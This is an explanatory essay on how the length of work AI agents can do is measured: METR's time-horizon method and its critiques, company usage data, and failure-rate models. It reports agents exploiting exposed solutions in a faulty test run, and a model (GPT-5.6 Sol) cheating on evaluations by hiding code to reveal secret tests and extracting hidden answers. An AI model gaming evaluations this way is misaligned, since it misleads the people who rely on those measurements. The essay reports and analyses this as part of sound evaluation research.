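In one faulty test run, agents carried a loophole from one task to the next. The researchers had accidentally left the project's hidden history accessible, and it contained the correct solutions. Agents in continuous sessions discovered this during the early tasks and had a 100% solve rate by the third. Agents that started fresh each time never used the loophole, because every reset erased what they had found. The researchers excluded this run from their results.

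They then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to handle continuous sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens in which the model succeeded at some tasks and failed at others. The model then does six more tasks without a reset. The reward for each task is 85% its own result and 15% the average result of the later tasks, so the incentivised episode covers all six. Training used only assistant tasks, and the table shows the percentage of coding tasks the model solved after training.

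| Training | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 |
| Single tasks after a long session | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, with no earlier session | 47.6 | 36.9 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long session (Seq-RL) | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Training on single tasks did not improve performance in continuous sessions, even though the tasks were the same as in Seq-RL. Most of the improvement came from training agents with a long history already in place. Practising six tasks in a row added little further accuracy but cut the agents' output by 21% to 41%. Rewarding the agent for later tasks also made only a small difference, perhaps because the tasks were independent and an agent had little to gain by preparing for the next one. In the two-option example, by contrast, one early sacrifice brings a benefit in every later episode.

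## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured?

Froger and colleagues counted how many tasks agents solved with and without resets, whereas METR's time horizon measures how long a single task can be before an agent fails at it half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it, which ranges from less than a minute to about 30 hours. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores alone did not show what an AI system could do in the real world. A score of 70% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have a rough idea of what a skilled worker gets done in four hours.

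### Timing people

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. Each task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that scores it as a success or a failure. People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools.

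METR usually times about four professionals on each task and asks them to work as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean suits a method that compares tasks by ratios because it averages times on a logarithmic scale. One very slow attempt also affects it less than it affects the ordinary average.

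For 29% of the tasks, or about 66, METR could not get a valid time this way, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had them. These long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, which solve nearly everything shorter.

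METR also limits what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could easily split them. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By this rule, the earlier example of converting dates in ten thousand files is a very short task, however many actions it takes.

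### Fitting a curve

To test a model, METR connects it to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and launches six independent runs on each task in the main set. Each run has a token limit and a time limit. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

The result is a long list of successes and failures, each paired with the time the task takes a person. METR fits a logistic curve to this list:

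ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. A higher α means a more capable agent. The slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time t doubles.

Some tasks are variants of one another, and an agent that solves one will probably solve the rest. METR therefore groups these variants into families and gives each task in a large family less weight. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of the 16 times it would count if every task had equal weight.

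The time horizon at any success rate q comes from setting p to q and solving for t:

log₂ t = (α − ln(q/(1 − q)))/β

At 50%, the logarithm of the odds is zero, so the horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and ln 4 is about 1.386, so

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Then 1.386/0.6 is 2.31, and 2^(−2.31) is about 0.20, so the 80% horizon is about 0.20 × 240, or 48 minutes. The same curve gives a predicted success rate for tasks of any other length.

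| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at four hours. It completes just over three quarters of one-hour tasks and about a third of eight-hour ones.

These numbers are close to METR's first results for GPT-5, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those results imply a slope of about 0.56. Someone who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time should therefore plan with a time horizon about a fifth of the 50% figure.

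Agents reach higher reliability only on much shorter tasks. In the worked case, the 99% horizon would be a little over a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a handful of broken tasks could change the result. The logistic shape is also an assumption, and a model in which agents fail at a constant rate would give a different curve.

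A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can mean that an agent reliably does half of them, or that it has an even chance of success on each one. METR found something in between for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across 26 AI systems, all of a system's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running an agent again after it fails will therefore often not help.

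### The results since March 2025

The first results, published in March 2025, covered models from 2019 onwards and showed the longest 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. This exponential trend fitted the data much better than the two alternatives METR tried, a straight line and a hyperbola, which eventually rises more steeply. METR rejects an S-shaped trend because growth has not yet slowed, so tiny changes in the measurements would lead to very different predictions of where the curve levels off.

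For version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
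| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time to see how much the horizon varies. Adding more long tasks made the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 much narrower, but it still ran from about three to twelve hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so later figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

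The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones. Older models scored lower on the revised suite and newer ones higher, so part of the faster trend comes from the choice of tasks.

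New models soon became too capable for this suite as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate falls to half. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

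METR called for much longer tasks in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones that require judgment, on which models did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

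Small differences in doubling time make a large difference to annual growth. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 7-fold at 131 days, 10-fold at 3.6 months, and 17-fold at 89 days. The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but both news reports say four, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like a slight acceleration. That November figure is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. It suggests that the recent fast pace has continued, but it does not show that growth has sped up again.

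Forecasters who knew the method well still underestimated the growth. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November, models had reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is in the upper part of that range. In March, Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours on the original kind of task. The November suite is too different from the original for its results to settle that forecast.

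### What the horizon leaves out

Agents usually finish a task much faster than people do, so a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR attributes this speed partly to agents taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, where a person would build it in stages, and they have less to look up. Conversely, the message filter can run for months even if the model inside it fails at any task that takes a person ten minutes.

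The horizon also doesn't measure memory across runs. METR's six runs on each task are independent, and an agent that carried notes from the first run to the second would spoil the test. Two assistants built on the same model would therefore get the same horizon even if one kept notes for years and the other kept nothing after each task. Memory within a run does matter, because an agent that loses track of what it has tried will do badly at long debugging tasks. In Chen, Wang and Qu's terms, METR tests long tasks and some of the memory they need, but only within one episode.

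METR times people who are new to each task, as a new hire or freelancer would be. Most professionals know the codebase they work on and have talked to the people who use it, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can do what a newcomer does in eight hours, which may be much less than an experienced employee does in a day.

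Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a single horizon figure for a model applies only to one kind of software work.

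### Equal ratios and equal gains

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. The formula also treats them as equal, because it assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's public data.

In their first model, they replaced the straight line with a curve that can bend:

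ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time, t, into difficulty for an AI. It has the same shape for all 26 systems and cannot fall as t rises. The fitted curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an AI can do it.

The second model is based on item-response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI systems are the pupils and the tasks are the questions. Each task gets its own difficulty, so two ten-minute tasks can differ in difficulty. The model also accounts for similar tasks and repeated runs, and its results show the same flat stretch.

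To see why a flat stretch distorts the chart, suppose difficulty rises by one unit with every doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only a fifth of a unit. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings, which add less than 0.8 units of difficulty. A model would then need less improvement to extend its horizon from 2 to 30 minutes, a 15-fold increase, than to double it anywhere outside that range.

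Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every family. They compared the predictions with those of a version of METR's method that uses one slope for all systems and usually predicts better than the standard version. Both new models were more accurate on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

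The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the criticism affects the account of past progress more than the assessment of current systems. Models in the GPT-4 era moved through the flat stretch, and their gains in minutes probably exaggerate how much they improved. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian also partly defend METR's chart. Their second model estimates each system's ability without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to Nguyen and Fithian's own. METR's points may therefore track general ability at these tasks well, even where the values in minutes are wrong. Because the rescaling was chosen to give the best match, the agreement supports the shape of the trend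 but not the units.

The method may not work well for other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that human completion time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks and in a study of a broad range of economically useful tasks. They also see no reason to expect the relationship between task length and difficulty to stay the same for tasks longer than today's. If difficulty leveled off between one week and one month, a modest improvement in models would raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, models could improve a good deal while the horizon hardly changed.

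### How far to trust the hours

METR's curve treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although that time may come from only two or three people or from one expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. If all the human times were too high or all too low by the usual difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28.

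If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor as well. Correcting the error moves all the points on a logarithmic chart up by the same distance, so the slope of the trend, which gives the doubling time, stays the same.

The doubling time is wrong only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. A task that takes an average engineer ten hours would then be recorded as shorter, while a ten-minute task would be recorded at about the right length. Correcting this would raise the horizons of recent models most and make growth faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

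METR's average leaves out failed human attempts, which is a more definite problem. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would need more than six hours to finish it. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47% in the reanalysis.

METR has examined a bias in the opposite direction. Random errors in human times mix easy and hard tasks together, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For a very capable model, which succeeds at most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon is too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short for the same reason. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one way of correcting for this cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything between no reduction and 60%. Multiplied together, this correction and ErnestScribbler's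 for failed attempts roughly cancel. That calculation is crude, because the two corrections overlap in ways nobody can work out from the published percentages, but it suggests that the headline figures are not obviously biased in one direction.

The estimated horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could have seen those tasks during training. Leaving them out usually changes the 50% horizon little, but it lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR traced this drop to the model's high scores on one set of public machine-learning tasks and thinks those scores were legitimate.

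The harness, the software around the model, also affects the measured time horizon. When METR moved to new testing software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 in the new system, while GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. These differences fall well inside the confidence intervals, but METR's results still describe a model together with its harness.

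Cheating may be the hardest of these problems to correct. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same simple harness. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests in one task, and extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer in another. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it didn't do, while counting it as failure may exclude tasks it could have done honestly. Undetected cheating also raises the measured horizon by an unknown amount.

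The trend is therefore more reliable than any single estimate. Horizons still double every few months under nearly every change that METR and its critics have made to the analysis. Those changes can erase a difference between two models of, for example, 12 hours versus 9, and for the most capable models even a twofold difference can be noise.

### Tasks of weeks and months

Even with better measurements of long tasks, Cotra argues, the idea of a time horizon may start to break down at several weeks of work, because longer tasks are easier to divide among people. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on exactly what happened before. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually divides quite well, and a project that takes years of human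 labour almost always has to be divided.

Many very long projects may therefore be, in Cotra's phrase, "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". METR requires that a task not split trivially into independent parts, so there might be few tasks of a year or more left to test. Cotra suggests that one might be a mathematician's year-long struggle with a single conjecture.

If this were completely right, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and others would do the parts, with written records so that no single agent needed to understand the whole. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because projects benefit from people who have an intuitive sense of the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more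 detailed records than human teams do, so the approach could work for a surprising share of software projects.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring such projects by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would. A project that a hundred people could finish in a week would then count as a week's work, even if it would take one person two years. This would separate work that takes long because there is a lot of it from work that takes long because each step can't start until the previous one is finished.

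## How long do agents work in practice?

In everyday use, most stretches of agent work are very short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that in interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or the user interrupted it.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests the drop came partly from the number of users doubling between January and mid-February, and partly from people returning from holiday and switching from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

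A turn can be much shorter than the project it belongs to. If an agent works on a program for ten hours and asks a question every 20 minutes, this method records thirty turns of 20 minutes. The same work also takes a shorter turn if the model is faster or if the agent hands parts of the work to several helpers at once. The figures cover only interactive sessions, so they probably leave out agents that start on a schedule, like the morning agent from the earlier examples.

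Agents of that kind do appear in Anthropic's other data set, a sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' own software. Claude rated groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. One of the highest-rated groups, at 8.0, was routine system monitoring during "heartbeat checks", in which an agent runs periodically to check whether anything needs attention. The sample contains only isolated calls, so it cannot show how long any of these agents had been in service.

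### Why the longest turns grew

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release, so better models do not fully explain the longer turns. Users also changed their habits as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching for problems.

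The agent ends many turns itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A developer could therefore lengthen turns by training the agent to ask fewer questions, even if the agent got no better at the work.

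Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth growth and figures from Anthropic's staff offer some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The comparison with METR's benchmark is weaker evidence. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours, while hardly any turn in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. But an agent working at five times human speed would do three and a half hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable.

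A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This figure adds up people's time across many sessions, so it could rise without any single turn getting longer.

### Runs of a day or more

Some agents have run for much longer, but most of the evidence comes from people describing their own systems. *StateM* reports a 22-hour run, and Nijkamp and colleagues describe a ten-day project in which the agent consulted a person about once every ten hours. These examples show that long runs are possible, but they are little help in estimating how often such attempts succeed, because teams have less reason to write up runs that stall early.

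In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That figure is how long a person would take, so the agent may have needed only hours. The definition also doesn't specify a success rate.

OpenAI has also published the total time its agents spend running. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day by October. It summarises *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the follow-up that OpenAI published in November.

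These figures add together the active time of every agent. The October average is about 46 hours a day for each researcher, so several agents must have been working at once. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. The same total could come from four agents running for eleven and a half hours each or from 46 agents running for an hour each, so growth in total runtime is not evidence that individual runs are getting longer.

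### How often delegated research succeeds

OpenAI's most useful figures show how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the researchers' sessions and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The chart omits tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

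The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The first two rows of the table give the success rates that The Rundown AI reports, and the last two give rough estimates of the corresponding time horizons. These estimates were made by placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points.

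| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. Success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March, so the 80% horizon was a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data.

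Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate rather than from better agents, since the mix of tasks changed between March and October. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

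Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It gives no success rate for tasks of a particular length, so it can't be converted into a time horizon.

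### Are the benchmark horizons too long?

Author and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam compares those forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, Naam's figures are about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, the same as the rough estimate in the table.

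The Google figure comes from material published with the company's Gemini 4 Argon model. The model's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

To get benchmark horizons for the comparison, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. For the models the companies used, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A model with a benchmark horizon of six hours or more at 80% success might therefore reach the same reliability in a company's own research only on tasks of a few minutes.

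The ratios are larger when Naam compares the internal figures with the strongest models available on 1 September. The converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in either forecast.

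Conversion error seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. The benchmark figures in this comparison were converted from an index into hours, not measured by METR, and the conversion magnifies errors because each equal step up the index multiplies the horizon. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so an error that large would give a model the horizon expected, at METR's latest rate of progress, of one released about a year and a half later.

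Naam also considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, if the strongest models in September were Anthropic's, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI and Google with estimates for the models they used themselves. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, nobody can check whether Anthropic's agents do better on real work.

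A third objection is that some real requests may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in somebody else's system, or to find an effect that does not exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and for most of METR's tasks, at least one person has succeeded. If a fifth of real requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and any less reliable agent would have no 80% horizon.

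The October figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. If a tenth of the requests at every length were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about twelvefold. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but a large part would remain.

Differences in how people estimate task lengths may explain some of the rest. Because METR mostly times newcomers, a task it records as four hours might count as two in a company's data if the classifier estimates times for experienced employees. Random errors in the classifier's estimates would also flatten the curve and make the 80% horizon too short, just as errors in human times do for METR. But leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes may make agents look better than they are, because those tasks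 are probably harder for them.

Using an 80% success threshold also widens the gap. At 50%, OpenAI's October results imply a horizon of a little over two hours, while METR's latest update reportedly gives recent models a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, which is about eighteen times as long. The trend also depends on the threshold. Between March and October, the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's benchmark, while the implied 80% horizon hardly changed.

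Naam is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons are many times longer than the tasks agents finish unaided in a research company. The claim that real-world progress is falling far behind has weaker support, because it depends on the 80% figures, which impossible requests and errors in task length distort most. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

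### Work without clear feedback

Most of METR's benchmark tasks have an answer that a program can check. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because the same kind of check can supply the reward. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgement in their November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its researchers scored them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to a Newsroom America report on an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

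Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". The finding that no design was useful is consistent with these ratings only if the bar was lower than what METR's researchers would want for their own work.

It is hard to say how fast this ability is growing. Faisal notes that the update includes few judgement tasks and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

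A benchmark horizon may predict unattended performance better in fields where an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes code can run the tests, find a mistake it made an hour earlier and correct it without help. An agent that designs an evaluation has no such test, so unless somebody reviews its work, it may spend further hours improving a design that was wrong from the start.

### From a benchmark horizon to useful work

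A longer benchmark horizon is good evidence that a model will do better on real tasks, especially well-defined software work, but it is a poor guide to how many hours of work someone can safely hand over. In the figures above, models that could do a week's work on METR's benchmark completed somewhat less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them.

A success rate of 46% can still make delegation worthwhile if checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping. If the researcher can check the agent's work in 15 minutes, and has to do the task anyway 54% of the time, delegating takes just under 1.9 hours of the researcher's time on average, which saves more than an hour. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

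## Does agent behaviour change at some length of run?

A cutoff between short and long runs would be easiest to defend if agents started to behave differently at a particular length. Lower success rates on longer tasks do not show that they do, because an agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute of work would also succeed less often as tasks got longer.

### A constant chance of failure

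Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this simple model explained METR's first results fairly well. Task length again means the time a person would need, so a minute here is a minute of human work. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ (lambda) per minute, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting S(t) to one half gives t = (ln 2)/λ. This length is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, and it is the same thing as METR's 50% horizon, t₅₀. In terms of the half-life, the chance of success is

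S(t) = 2^(−t/t₅₀)

and the horizon at any other success rate q is

t_q = t₅₀ × (ln q)/(ln 0.5)

For a success rate of 80%, the ratio of logarithms is about 0.322, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 77 minutes. Its 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes.

A constant failure rate could arise if a task consists of many steps that must all succeed and the agent cannot repair its mistakes. In this model, the risk does not depend on how the work is divided, so an hour of work carries the same risk whether it is one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks in a row.

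In this model, agent behaviour doesn't change at any particular length of run. An agent that has worked correctly for ten hours is exactly as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first. The half-life is only the length at which the success rate falls to 50%, and the same curve gives a shorter length for a success rate of 80%. Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

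Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. But the exponential curve predicts a 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports one four to six times as long. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks than their 50% horizons and a constant failure rate would predict.

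The human results in METR's data depart further from the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant rate would leave a success rate of 0.4%, yet people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. (The essay itself gives 6% as the prediction, but that figure halves the success rate at each doubling of length, when it should square it.)

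In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/t₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

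| Human time | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |

None of the curves has a sharp bend that could serve as a cutoff. Hamilton also found that k had changed little as models improved. The same curve stretched over longer tasks with newer models, so a cutoff at any point on it would have moved with each release.

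### What success rates cannot show

The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if the agent gets no more reliable as it works. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and that the agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard ones and 16 hours on the easy ones. It fails 27% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate is 35.6% on eight-hour tasks and 34.0% on nine-hour tasks, so fewer than 5% of the runs that last eight hours seem to fail in the ninth. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the overall rate drops because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the ninth hour, and almost all the remaining runs are on easy ones.

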